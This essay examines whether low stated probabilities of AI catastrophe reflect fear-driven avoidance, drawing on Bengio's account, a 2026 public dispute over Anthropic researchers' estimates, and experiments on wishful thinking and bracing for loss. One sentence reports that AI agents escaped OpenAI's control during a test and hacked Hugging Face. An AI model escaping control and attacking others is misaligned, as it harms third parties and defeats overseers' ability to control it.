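# Defensive Minimization: Low Stated Probabilities of Catastrophe as a Way of Coping with Fear

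## Why a low estimate of AI catastrophe might express avoidance

Defensive minimization means judging a threat less likely or less serious than one's own evidence suggests, because it is distressing to think about. Most research on it concerns illness, climate change and laboratory tasks. Applied to artificial intelligence, the idea is that some people who call an AI-caused catastrophe very unlikely do so partly to avoid a frightening thought. People more often suspect that high estimates come from fear.

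Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and Turing Award winner, has described something close to this in himself. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an August 2023 essay about how he changed his mind, he recalls reading a preprint of *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2019 book on the danger of losing control over superhuman AI. He writes that he understood the arguments "intellectually" but had not digested what they meant for him and his career. He went on feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way" when it came to misuse and catastrophe. It is painful to think that one may have contributed to something very destructive, and he believes human nature inclines people to brush the thought aside or take comfort in reassuring arguments. In an interview with TIME the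 same month, he compared the experience to thinking you had acted well all your life and then hearing that you had been building a bomb.

This is one person's recollection, written after he had changed his mind and his earlier calm needed explaining. The same essay also gives ordinary reasons for both the calm and the change, which could have led someone with no feelings about the matter to the same views. Bengio had thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and he expected society to collect large benefits well before any danger arrived. His view then changed with the evidence. When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for failures and found some, but within a month or two its command of language had impressed him. By the time of the essay, he put human-level AI at 5 to 20 years away, with 90% confidence.

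Bengio describes feeling this pain in 2023, when he was accepting the conclusion, but he had been looking away from it in the years before. He infers that the pain explains the earlier avoidance. His distress also had as much to do with his view of himself as doing good as with dread of extinction, and someone outside the field would mostly lack the first motive.

### The dispute of September 2026

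Three years later, a public argument broke out about such estimates. On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from the AI company Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at its rival OpenAI, and he accused both of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), then backed him. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) quotes Hubinger putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

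Little of this was new. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, had been giving figures of 10% to 20% for years. But Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, while a very similar resignation post by OpenAI's Jan Leike in 2024 drew 6.1 million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributes the difference largely to timing, since a backlash against data centres had already turned many Americans against the industry. In July, OpenAI had also disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped its control during a test and hacked another company, Hugging Face.

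Politicians took the warning seriously. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was preparing a bill to pause AI development. Hubinger's figure came weeks before Anthropic's shares went on the market, and many other people treated it as a blunder or a sales technique. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, answered that he and his colleagues were simply scared. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces his post and several other people's.

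Some writers have also questioned the motives of doubters. In 2026 The Nation published an article by David Futrelle titled *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, and "denier" usually imputes a motive. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the charge more gently. The writer thinks *AI as Normal Technology*, a widely read essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is still popular mainly "because people would like it to be true, myself included". This is offered as a guess about readers, and it is a fair statement of the avoidance hypothesis.

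### Figure, belief and feeling

Researchers informally call a figure like Hubinger's a p(doom), meaning a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Because "comparable" is vague, two people who both say 1% may have different events in mind. Hubinger was talking about the death of every human within ten years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given 25% for things going "really, really badly", which covers many more outcomes.

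A stated probability is the figure a person gives when asked. Belief is how likely the person actually takes the event to be, and the two can differ, through carelessness or on purpose. Affect is feeling, such as fear or dread. To show how much a probability and the feeling about it can differ, Wiggins (2026), in *Why Doesn’t the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, imagines a cheap new form of nuclear power that carries a 10% chance of killing all human life over 50 years. He thinks most of us would hold off on using it. Yet people hear similar odds for AI without a comparable reaction. To explain this, Wiggins invokes the affect heuristic, the habit of judging a risk by the emotion it provokes.

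His explanation is an alternative to defensive minimization, though the two are easy to confuse. A person who feels nothing about a danger may judge it small without avoiding anything. Defensive minimization requires distress, or at least the onset of distress, which judging the danger small then relieves. Bengio's essay offers some support for both explanations. He says that the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent compared with humans that "it was difficult to feel a threat", which suggests that he had no fear to relieve.

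A confident low expectation, by contrast, is a low estimate that rests on the person's reading of the evidence and would stay low if the threat were not frightening. Such an estimate can still be wrong. In their 2007 review, *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, the psychologists Krizan and Windschitl point out that people can be too optimistic for reasons unrelated to their wishes. Some underestimate their risk of a disease because they don't know what makes a person vulnerable to it. A roulette player may expect the desired slot to come up because he misunderstands chance. So even showing that an estimate of 1% is far too low would not prove that fear produced it.

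### Why nobody will score the forecast

Krizan and Windschitl also explain why forecasts might resist wishful thinking better than other judgments do. They build on the psychologist Ziva Kunda's observation that people reach the conclusion they want only as far as they can reasonably justify it. They add what they call verifiability constraints, meaning that people who believe someone can or will check a judgment against the truth have a reason to keep their desires out of it. People who predict that the stock market will rise tomorrow know they will soon find out whether they were right. They may also temper their optimism for fear of disappointment. People who rate their own character, or the strength of an argument they dislike, don't face a similar check.

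A forecast of human extinction looks like the first kind of judgment and behaves like the second. If the event happens, no one is left to mark the forecasts, or to be disappointed. If it does not happen, the marking tells very little. Suppose one forecaster puts extinction within ten years at 1% and another at 10%, and the ten years pass safely. The lower forecaster had given that outcome a probability of 0.99 and the higher one 0.90, so the result favours the lower figure by

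0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1.

If one forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 1%, another puts it at 10%, and extinction doesn't happen, an onlooker who initially trusted both equally would end up only about 52% in favour of the lower forecaster. Their Brier scores, a common measure of error equal to the squared gap between forecast and outcome, would be 0.0001 and 0.01 on a scale that runs to 1. Weather forecasters make hundreds of predictions, so small differences like this add up until the better forecaster stands out, but extinction allows only one trial.

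Krizan and Windschitl were not writing about AI, so applying their idea to it is an inference, and a limited one. Removing the check allows bias but doesn't create it, and people become as free to overstate the danger as to understate it. Kunda's requirement of a reasonable justification still applies, at least among colleagues who ask for reasons. Some of those reasons also get tested. Bengio, for example, believed that human-level AI was decades or centuries away until events changed his mind. The last step, from very capable machines to the death of everyone, has had no such test, so wishful thinking would be least constrained there.

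### Four readings of "1%"

Suppose someone, asked for the chance that AI wipes out humanity, answers "one per cent".

Someone who gives a low estimate may have thought about the case for catastrophe and found it weak. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) argues that even if machines become superintelligent and want to take over, somebody still has to explain how this leads to the complete annihilation of the species. He has never seen anyone do so with any sophistication. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport doubts an earlier step. He describes the systems as programs that repeatedly ask a language model what to do next and then do it, and he does not believe that these can become superintelligent on their own. Both arguments are open to dispute, but either could reflect a confident low expectation, because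 each rests on a specific claim that should raise the estimate if it proved wrong. Newport is also furious with the AI companies and expects their agents to do serious harm, so a low estimate of extinction need not come from a calm temperament.

The same answer could express avoidance. In that case, she has met arguments that trouble her and that, by her own standards, justify an estimate above 1%. But she finds the thought of catastrophe hard to bear, so she looks for anything that eases it and settles on the low figure. She may cite Marcus's argument word for word. She may not be aware of doing any of this, and if the defence works, she may not feel afraid.

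She may also have hardly thought about it. Gold (2026) complains in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that such probabilities come from no data, model or observations, only from prior opinion and judgment. He is criticizing Hubinger's 10%, but the complaint applies equally to 1%. Axios suggests that 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside the laboratories. People outside them can likewise use 1% to mean "I doubt it". A person can also borrow a figure from the people around her. Lichtenberg notes that observers who see enough others endorse a belief often stop weighing their own judgment and copy the group. Some people decline to give a number at all. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote during the September dispute that he did not know what his probabilities were on literal extinction, though he found the pace of AI "frankly terrifying". If an interviewer had pressed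 him for a number, his answer would have revealed little about what he believed and nothing about how afraid he was.

Lastly, she may be choosing the figure for its effect on listeners. The public has mostly suspected this of high figures. Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, reports that sceptics see the companies' warnings as a way to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon alleged the reverse, writing that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and express fear in private. If he is right, some moderate public statements come from people who believe the probability of catastrophe is high and are fully aware of their fear, so those statements would be tact or public relations rather than a defence against it.

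These readings can overlap in one person, as they seem to have done in Bengio. Still, an interviewer may be able to detect a careless number by asking what it is based on, and a former colleague can sometimes expose a tactical one. Avoidance is harder to distinguish from a reasoned expectation, because in both cases the speaker is sincere and can give arguments, possibly the same ones. The two differ in what she would say if catastrophe frightened her less, which nobody can observe directly.

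It would not be enough either to find that people who badly want AI to turn out well also expect it to. Krizan and Windschitl cite a study of the 1932 American presidential election in which 93% of Roosevelt's supporters predicted that he would win and 73% of Hoover's supporters predicted a win for Hoover. Wishing may have shaped those predictions, but what voters knew about a candidate could have shaped both their preference and their forecast, and some may have come to prefer the candidate they already expected to win. AI developers also have some control over the outcome. An engineer who badly wants to prevent a disaster may work harder to prevent it, and can reasonably lower her estimate as a result. For these reasons, Krizan and Windschitl reserve the term desirability bias for a causal effect of wanting an outcome on how likely one judges it. They accept as evidence only studies in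 which the experimenter varied how desirable the outcome was and the participants had no real control over it.

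## How anxiety can lower a probability estimate

In standard economic theory, a belief is useful only because it guides decisions, so a person does best to believe whatever the evidence supports. Some economists instead use models of belief-based utility, in which a belief can also be pleasant or painful to hold. For example, someone who expects to fall seriously ill next year suffers this year, even if the illness never comes. The part of present well-being that comes from looking ahead is called anticipatory utility. Its unpleasant side, distress about a bad outcome that may come later, is called anticipatory anxiety. A person who comes to expect less harm therefore feels some relief now, whatever happens later.

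### Relief now, mistakes later

George Akerlof and William Dickens applied this idea to dangerous jobs in 1982. In their model, as Brunnermeier and Parker describe it in *Optimal Expectations* (2005), people choose an industry knowing that they will later play down its hazards to themselves to feel less afraid. They may then fail to invest in safety technology. In 2001, Andrew Caplin and John Leahy brought anticipatory feelings into formal economic models more generally.

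Brunnermeier and Parker argue that the pleasure of optimism doesn't lead everyone to believe that nothing bad will ever happen, because beliefs also affect actions. A person who enjoys believing she will be rich tomorrow will also save less today. So they suppose that people's beliefs balance the pleasure of optimism against the harm from the bad decisions it leads to.

A little optimism nearly always brings more relief than harm. Decisions based on an accurate belief are already about as good as they can be, so a slight error hardly worsens them, while the relief begins with even the smallest error. If the harm grows with the square of the error, an error ten times as large brings ten times the relief but a hundred times the harm. The theory therefore predicts some optimistic bias in anyone who feels dread, and more of it where mistakes do little harm.

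People can lower their estimates without meaning to. Brunnermeier and Parker treat the process as "hard-wired and subconscious" and assume that people don't know their beliefs may be biased. In their framework, a person can also regard a possible event as impossible, but not the reverse.

Bénabou and Tirole (2016), in *Mindful Economics*, describe the same trade-off as a choice between two responses to bad news. A person can accept the news as true, which leads to better decisions but means living with grim prospects, possibly for a long time. Or she can respond defensively, which makes life easier "until the day of reckoning".

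None of these economists was writing about AI, but their theory applies to it fairly clearly. Most people's opinions about extinction have almost no effect on whether it happens, so a mistaken opinion does them very little harm, and they get all of any relief it brings. A mistake by the chief executive of an AI company could matter a great deal, but even he would bear only a small part of the harm himself.

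### A formula for the bias

Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, turned this reasoning into a model that they could test. Consider someone who has looked at the evidence and, without any distortion, would put the probability of a dangerous situation at p. She ends up with a chosen belief, p̂, which may be lower. The other symbols are:

- σ, how much anxiety about the future weighs on her;
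- q, the probability that harm follows if the dangerous situation is real;
- Z, how bad the harm would be for her;
- M, the reward for holding an accurate belief;
- λ, the mental effort of deceiving herself, which is greater when the evidence is clear.

Her anxiety is σqZ multiplied by p̂, so lowering p̂ reduces it. Two costs pull the other way. Under the payment rule in the model, moving away from p reduces her expected reward by ½M(p − p̂)². Self-deception costs her another λ(p − p̂)². The harm itself, if it comes, does not depend on what she believes, so it drops out of the calculation. She therefore does best with the p̂ that makes

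−σqZp̂ − (M/2 + λ)(p − p̂)²

as large as possible. At that point, the relief from lowering the belief slightly further equals the added cost, so σqZ = (M + 2λ)(p − p̂). Rearranging gives

p̂ = p − σqZ/(M + 2λ).

The bias toward low estimates increases with anxiety and the size of the harm, and is smaller when accuracy is better rewarded or the evidence is clearer.

Suppose a person's evidence supports a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe, and σqZ is 0.06. If accuracy matters to her and the evidence is fairly clear (M = 2, λ = 1), she subtracts 0.06/4, or 1.5 percentage points, and believes 8.5%. If accuracy brings no reward, as when nobody will ever score the forecast (M = 0, λ = 1), her estimate falls to 7%. If the evidence is also vague enough to make self-deception easy (M = 0, λ = 0.4), she subtracts 7.5 points and believes 2.5%.

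These numbers are illustrative. No one has measured σ, Z or λ for anybody's fear of AI. Lowering λ to 0.3 would have reduced her estimate to zero. The formula subtracts the same amount whatever the starting estimate. Someone whose evidence supported 50% would move to 42.5%, and few listeners would notice the difference. Her fall from 10% to 2.5% changes how she sounds in an argument about AI.

### Five experiments with shocks and losses

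Engelmann and colleagues ran five experiments that meet Krizan and Windschitl's standard for showing a desirability bias, with 1,714 participants in all.

The first four experiments shared a design. On each trial, a participant saw one of two kinds of pattern and had to say which it was. The experimenters had announced beforehand that one kind was dangerous, meaning that if it appeared, there was a one-in-three chance of an electric shock or a loss of money within the next eight seconds. The participant's answer did not affect this risk, and a correct answer could earn a bonus, so the sensible strategy was to report what one saw. The experimenters measured wishful thinking as accuracy on safe patterns minus accuracy on dangerous ones. They occasionally switched which pattern was dangerous so that a habit of giving one answer, such as "left", could not explain the difference.

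In the shock experiment, 60 people at a laboratory in Amsterdam each completed 216 trials. The experimenters first adjusted the shock for each person until he or she rated it between 7 and 9 out of 10 for pain. In each trial, a patch of stripes appeared for 0.15 seconds, leaning slightly left or right. Participants judged which way it leaned and said how confident they were, under a payment rule that rewarded honesty. If a participant said she was 70% sure, her chance of the prize depended on whether her answer was right, unless the computer offered a lottery with better odds than 70%. Overstating or understating her confidence could only lower her chance of winning.

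The other experiments took place online. Participants started with a sum of money and watched it shrink, and one version showed an animation of an exploding bag of money.

| Experiment | Participants | Task | Threat | Accuracy on safe patterns minus accuracy on dangerous ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Which way one patch of stripes leans | Electric shock | about 4 points |
| 2 | 221 | Which way one patch of stripes leans | Losing money | about 17 points |
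| 3 | 426 | Which way a series of eight patches mostly leans | Losing money | about 4 points |
| 4 | 407 | Whether most of 100 dots are red or blue | Losing money | about 8 points |
| 5, loss version | 300 | Which way one patch of stripes leans | Losing money | about 14 points |
| 5, gain version | 300 | Which way one patch of stripes leans | Missing a gain | about −5 points |

Across the first four experiments, participants correctly identified 78.1% of the safe patterns and 69.8% of the dangerous ones. Guessing would have given 50%, so the threat removed almost a third of their advantage over chance. In all four experiments, the gap was wider for patterns that were harder to read. With shocks, it was about 2.5 points on easy and medium patterns and about 8 on the hardest, and only the gap on the hardest patterns was statistically reliable.

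The results suggest that the threat pushed people's answers in a particular direction, rather than just making people clumsy. Clumsiness would have lowered accuracy overall. But in Experiments 2 and 4, which included trials on which nobody could lose anything, accuracy on those trials was between accuracy on the safe patterns and accuracy on the dangerous ones. Clumsiness should also have reduced accuracy most on easy patterns, where people could tell that they were in danger, but it fell more on hard ones.

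Some participants might also have thought, despite the instructions, that answering "safe" would make them safe. When the researchers asked afterwards what had caused the losses, 81% of participants in Experiments 2 to 4 answered correctly. The average gap was 8.3 points for those participants and 9.7 for the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Experiment 5 compared losses with gains. One group started with £16 and lost 50p whenever the dangerous pattern appeared. The other started with nothing and gained 50p whenever the lucky pattern appeared. Over 32 trials, both groups could expect to finish with £8. Wishful thinking appeared only in the group facing losses. Participants in the group that could gain money leaned towards the disappointing answer by about 5 points, a statistically significant reversal. The researchers suspect these participants were hedging, because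 someone who correctly answers "no gain" at least has a chance of the accuracy bonus. The reversal was small and no longer significant among people who called themselves risk-seeking, which fits this explanation.

So bad prospects, but not good ones, biased people's judgments, which is the best evidence here that something like fear was responsible. The link to anxiety itself is weaker. In Experiment 5, the loss group rated its anxiety only modestly higher than the gain group did (3.32 versus 2.88 on a five-point scale), yet the groups differed by about 19 points in wishful thinking. In Experiment 2, raising the stakes produced a larger difference in anxiety, from 3.39 to 4.15, without clearly changing the bias.

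Comparing individuals is also inconclusive. Those who reported more anxiety showed somewhat more wishful thinking, by about 1.5 points for each step on the scale, but the relation was only marginally significant. Its direction is hard to predict from theory, because anxious people have more to gain from deceiving themselves, but those who are good at it should end up calmer. For the same reason, asking people how worried they are about AI would not reliably show whose low estimates come from fear.

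### How far beliefs actually moved

The gap in accuracy exaggerates the underlying change in belief because it counts the same bias twice, once when a person misses a dangerous pattern and again when she correctly calls a safe one safe. The shock experiment measured belief more directly by asking participants how confident they were. On average, they put the probability that they had seen a shock pattern at 48.57%, when the true figure was 50%. The difference was small but statistically reliable.

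If fear lowered an estimate of AI catastrophe by the same number of percentage points, 10% would become about 8.6%. If it instead lowered the odds by the same proportion, 10% would become about 9.5%, so in both cases the estimate would stay far above 1%.

Experiment 2 found a much larger effect. A gap of 17 points means participants reported a dangerous pattern on roughly 41.5% of trials, or 8.5 points below half, assuming the two kinds appeared equally often. Subtracting the same 8.5 points from an estimate of 10% would leave 1.5%, while reducing the odds by the same proportion would leave about 7.3%. The experiments can't show which method is right, because the true chance of a dangerous pattern was always around one half. Participants in Experiment 2 also had to pick one of two answers, so a slight change in belief could reverse an answer, and their answers may have moved further than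 their beliefs.

An earlier discussion paper with the same title, *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, covers only the shock experiment. In it, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2019) report that 63% of participants were less accurate on shock patterns and 67% believed in them less. The rest showed no effect or the reverse, perhaps because they were bracing themselves for the shock. For most individuals, even 216 trials were too few to rule out chance. Only 8 of the 60 participants showed a clear effect in accuracy, and 11 showed one in their stated beliefs.

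The later experiments suggest that these differences are partly real. When Engelmann and colleagues split each person's trials into two halves, wishful thinking in one half correlated with wishful thinking in the other at around 0.5, making it almost as stable as people's skill at the task. Some people seem consistently more prone to the bias than others, at least for an hour or so and on one kind of problem. It is unknown whether the same people would also play down a danger like AI.

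### Where the model fails

The formula implies that the bias is proportional to the sum at stake. Engelmann and colleagues tested this in Experiment 2, where participants could lose 10p in one part and £5 in another. The bias should have been fifty times as large with the £5 loss, but wishful thinking was about 2.7 points greater, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Each loss was a fifth of what the participant started with, which weakens the comparison because people may have reacted to the fraction instead of the sum. But they did say that the larger losses made them more anxious.

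Even if the prospect of losing ten pence can distort judgment, the experiments do not support the conclusion that the prospect of everyone's death must distort it enormously. If the formula held literally, an outcome as terrible as extinction would push nearly every frightened person's estimate to zero. Yet Hubinger's estimate was above 10%, although by Drake Thomas's account he and his colleagues were scared.

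The formula also predicts that paying people more for accuracy will reduce the bias. But in the first three experiments, raising the bonus from €1 to €20, from 10p to £8, or from 5p to £10 made no significant difference. Participants took longer over their answers and said they concentrated harder, so they had noticed the money, but they could not see the patterns any better. In Experiment 2, on high-bonus trials with a dangerous pattern, the bias cost them an expected 87p, or about ten minutes' pay on the website where they had signed up.

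The dot task was different because effort could help. Participants had up to 40 seconds to look at the dots. About 9% said they always counted them, 38% sometimes did and 53% never did. Among those who sometimes counted, a larger bonus reduced wishful thinking. Those who always counted got 88% of their answers right, compared with 73% for those who never did, and they showed no significant wishful thinking, though there were only 36 of them. People chose whether to count, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, larger bonuses seem to have reduced wishful thinking only when they led people to get better evidence.

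Brunnermeier and Parker had expected people to think harder and correct themselves when the stakes were high. Engelmann and colleagues suggest instead that self-deception may be largely automatic. In their revised model, it costs nothing up to some limit and is impossible beyond that. The chosen belief then becomes

p̂ = p − L,

where L is the most that a person can deceive herself given the evidence in front of her. Clearer evidence makes L smaller. As long as she is already at the limit, a worse outcome or a bigger bonus changes nothing.

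In the worked example, removing the reward for accuracy lowered the estimate from 8.5% to 7%, but the experiments give little reason to expect that drop. Making the evidence vaguer lowered the estimate further, to 2.5%. The experiments support a decrease in this case, but its size came from the numbers chosen for the example.

The experiments also weaken one argument for thinking that forecasts of extinction are especially prone to bias, which is that nobody will ever score them. People were biased even though every answer had a known truth and could earn money. The absence of scoring may matter less than the vagueness of the evidence. The experiments don't settle this, because they varied only the size of the reward, and even a 5p bonus depended on being right. Participants also got no feedback after individual answers, so the experiments can't show whether people learn to correct the bias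 when they see their errors.

The evidence about AI catastrophe is certainly vague, so the revised model leaves room for bias, but it is hard to say how much, because a stripe that leans too slightly to see is ambiguous in a different way from a long argument about what superintelligent machines would do. It is also unclear whether more study would help. Anyone can settle the dot problem by counting, but there is no equivalent for the probability of extinction. Bénabou and Tirole cite studies in which people who scored highest on tests of reflection and numeracy were more likely than others to explain away unwelcome evidence on charged subjects such as climate change and gun control. That bias may owe more to political loyalty than to fear, but it means that a researcher who has spent years on the arguments about AI may only have become better at dismissing evidence, rather than better informed.

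The AI case differs from these experiments in two other ways. Participants waited at most eight seconds to learn the outcome, whereas someone who fears AI may live with that fear for decades. Participants could also do nothing to prevent the shock or the loss, while some people who fear AI can try to make it safer. Engelmann and colleagues list both the length of the wait and the chance to avert the harm as questions for future experiments. A long wait might make denial more valuable, but it might also give people time to get used to the idea. In the shock experiment, wishful thinking was more than twice as strong in the first half as in the second, which may be a sign of people getting used to the threat, although the difference could have been chance.

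## How the same fear can raise an estimate or leave it unchanged

Psychologists have studied how hopes and fears affect forecasts since at least the 1950s. They have found shifts in both directions, and often no shift at all. In most of the experiments by Engelmann and colleagues, people facing a threat leaned towards believing that they were safe, but the wider research does not support a general rule.

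### Yes-or-no answers and numbers

For their 2007 review, Krizan and Windschitl found only 17 reports of experiments that varied how desirable an outcome was, most of them about games of chance. The psychologist Marks introduced the design that later experiments followed in 1951. She showed children packs of cards, told them what share of each pack had pictures, and asked whether they expected to draw one. A picture would win the child a point with some packs and lose a point with others. When one card in ten was a picture, almost half of the children expected to draw one if it would win a point, and none did if it would lose a point. The gap was much smaller among undergraduates who played the same game in 1953. Across all the packs, 61% expected the card when it would win them points and 48% when it would lose them points.

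Other experimenters asked for a probability or a confidence rating instead of a yes or no. Krizan and Windschitl pooled the results:

| Setting | Type of answer | Samples | People | Average effect of wanting the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games of chance | Yes-or-no prediction | 12 | 841 | odds ratio 2.26 |
| Games of chance | Probability or confidence | 9 | 286 | g = 0.01 |
| Natural settings, mostly contests | Probability | 5 | 409 | g = 0.20 |

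An odds ratio of 2.26 is about what you would get if 60% of people predicted a card when drawing it won them money and 40% predicted it when drawing it lost them money. The other measure, g, is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. A g of 0.01 is practically nothing, and 0.20 is small. If people's estimates of some risk had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a g of 0.20 would be a shift of 3 points.

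One possible reason that wishes affect predictions but not numbers is that a prediction can force people to guess. Someone who knows that half the cards have pictures can answer "50%" whatever she hopes for, and she may also feel that she would have to defend a number. But if she must say yes or no, neither answer has better support, and hope can decide which one she gives. A later review, *Wishful Thinking about the Future* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2009), describes a test of this idea with trivia questions. Having a financial stake in one of the answers made almost no difference to people's predictions, except when the two answers seemed equally plausible, which suggests that people who have to guess tend to guess optimistically.

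The strongest evidence for wishful thinking concerns yes-or-no answers, such as saying "no" when asked whether AI will wipe out humanity. The evidence that wishes bias numerical estimates, such as a p(doom) of 1%, is much weaker. But wishes may have had little effect on the card players' numbers only because the players could work out the right answer from the pack. Nobody can do that for AI, and a figure given on the spot may be close to a guess.

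The experiments in natural settings are a better comparison, and their results vary widely. In two of them, people watching a dart contest rated their own team's chance of winning 3 to 10 points higher than the opposing team's members rated it. In Krizan and Windschitl's own experiment, participants stood to earn more if a teammate won a trivia contest, and they showed no overall bias. They were too optimistic about easy subjects, such as fast food chains, and too pessimistic about hard ones, such as baroque music. Wanting the teammate to win apparently made them think about what the teammate knew and forget that the opponent would find baroque music hard too. In the same way, someone who badly wants AI to turn out well may pay close attention to research on making it safe. If that research looks weak to her, her hopes could raise her estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

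Drawing attention to an outcome can also raise estimates of its probability, which can look like wishful thinking. Bar-Hillel and colleagues promised people money if a particular team won its World Cup match, and estimates of that team's chances rose. In a follow-up, the researchers singled the team out in the questionnaire without offering money and got similar results. A survey question about extinction also draws attention to it, which might raise the estimates of people who have no feelings about it.

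Feelings may also affect the words that people attach to a number. In a 1996 experiment by Windschitl and Wells, people judged how likely they were to roll a six. Their numerical answers were the same whether a six would win or lose them money, but on a scale of verbal labels, they rated a six as less likely when it would win. Similarly, two people who both put AI catastrophe at 5% could call it "remote" or "a real possibility" depending on how they feel.

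### Bad outcomes that seem likelier

Vosgerau (2010), in *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, proposed that strong feelings about an outcome make it seem likelier, whether the outcome is good or bad. Having a stake in an outcome is arousing, and on his account people mistake the arousal for a sign that the outcome is likely. In one of his tasks, participants received $3 and would lose it if enough of four dice throws came up six. The first of his four studies found that arousal raised judgments of likelihood. The second traced the increase to people misreading arousal that came from having a stake in the outcome, and the third found the same misreading for desirable and undesirable events. The fourth tested soccer fans. Those who imagined watching a match live, which is more exciting than watching a delayed broadcast, gave their team a higher chance of winning when asked about winning and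 a higher chance of losing when asked about losing.

If Vosgerau is right, a person who cares a great deal about AI could sound like a pessimist when asked how likely a catastrophe is and like an optimist when asked about a good outcome. But his results have not replicated well. FORRT's *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, a page in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat them, a 2016 paper by de Molière and Harris. The attempt failed, and the combined data favoured there being no effect. De Molière's doctoral thesis, *Interdependence of utility and probability estimates* (2015), also reports four experiments that did not reproduce his findings, probably the same ones as in the 2016 paper. She also measured arousal through the skin's electrical response and found no sign that people were misreading it.

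The narrower claim that bad outcomes seem more likely than neutral ones has better support. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, asked 389 people in the United States to imagine a container falling from the air onto a map crossed by underground streams. Some participants were told that a container landing on a stream would poison a city's water and kill thousands, and others that it would slightly change the taste of the water. The map was the same, but people thought the container was more likely to hit a stream when the result would be deadly. They also gave the bad outcome a higher probability in a second scenario, about losing $100 at dice.

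The researchers then tried real money with 200 people on a London campus. Each participant considered a game with a bag of six counters, one of them red, and four draws, with the counter going back into the bag each time. In one version, drawing red at least once meant that the player lost £5. People put the chance of this at 45.7% on average, compared with 37.2% when nothing was at stake. The correct answer is

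1 − (5/6)⁴ = 51.8%.

The people considering a loss gave higher estimates, but on average they were also closer to the truth. Fear can therefore raise an estimate without making it too high. But when the researchers repeated the game with better controls, the loss made no overall difference. They think the two results may differ only by chance.

These experiments tested a better-known claim, that people think bad things happen to others and not to them. Much of the evidence for it comes from surveys that ask people to compare their own risk with the average person's, on a scale from −3 (much lower) to +3 (much higher). Harris and colleagues show that such a survey can produce apparent optimism even when nobody is biased. Suppose 6% of people will get lung cancer and everyone knows whether they will get it. The 6% answer +3, and the rest, who are only slightly safer than average, answer −1.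 The average is then 0.06 × 3 − 0.94 × 1 = −0.76, which looks like optimism although every answer is correct. In four experiments without this flaw, people did not rate their own risk lower than someone else's. The claim would have little bearing on extinction anyway, since everyone would share the outcome.

De Molière favours another explanation, that bad outcomes seem likelier because people allow for the harm of being wrong. Underestimating a danger usually does more harm than overestimating it. Suppose someone thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe could be anything from 0% to 20%, with every figure in between equally plausible. If errors in both directions are equally harmful, she should say 10%. If each point of underestimation does three times as much harm as each point of overestimation, she should say 15%, which leaves only a quarter of the range above her figure. The extra five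 points are a safety margin, which she could add calmly.

In de Molière's experiments, only people with a sense of power gave higher probabilities to bad events. The effect also depended on whether someone could control the event, as one would expect if people raise their estimates in order to act on them. This may help explain why Engelmann and colleagues found the opposite. Their participants could do nothing about the shock, and missing a dangerous pattern was no worse for them than misjudging a safe one. The explanation is incomplete, because the people judging the bag of counters could do nothing about the draw either. For it to hold, they would have to have carried over a habit of caution from ordinary life.

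### Expecting the worst as a defence

People sometimes lower their hopes so that a bad result will hurt less. The psychologist Julie Norem studied one form of this, defensive pessimism, which some people use as a tactic before an exam or other performance. James Shepperd and colleagues found a more general tendency, which they call bracing for loss. In one of their experiments, students heard that they might receive an additional bill from their university. Students who were short of money rated their chance of getting one higher than better-off students did. In another, students heard about an enzyme deficiency that the researchers had invented, and were more pessimistic about testing positive when they believed it was severe. Krizan and Windschitl report that people show this pessimism only when the bad news would affect them personally, and that it seems to grow as the news gets closer.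 Anxiety and thoughts about the possible bad news seem to be its main causes.

So the same fear could lead one person to play down a danger and another to play it up. Playing it down brings relief now, while playing it up means less peace of mind now but a smaller shock later.

Bracing for extinction could make the bad news that may come before it less disappointing, such as the release of an AI system with an ability people had hoped was years away, even though nobody would be left to feel disappointed by extinction itself. A high p(doom) might also end the strain of uncertainty, or excuse someone from efforts she now considers hopeless. A religious believer who thinks the end of this world will bring a better one could find a high probability of the end comforting in itself. These are conjectures, since the studies of bracing concerned bills, test results and similar personal setbacks.

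It is also unclear whether people who brace believe what they say. Krizan and Windschitl suggest such people might look for evidence to support a gloomy forecast, or might judge the evidence fairly and then make their answer more pessimistic. In the second case, a person could say 30% while thinking 10%. Others keep quiet about their optimism because they feel voicing it would tempt fate.

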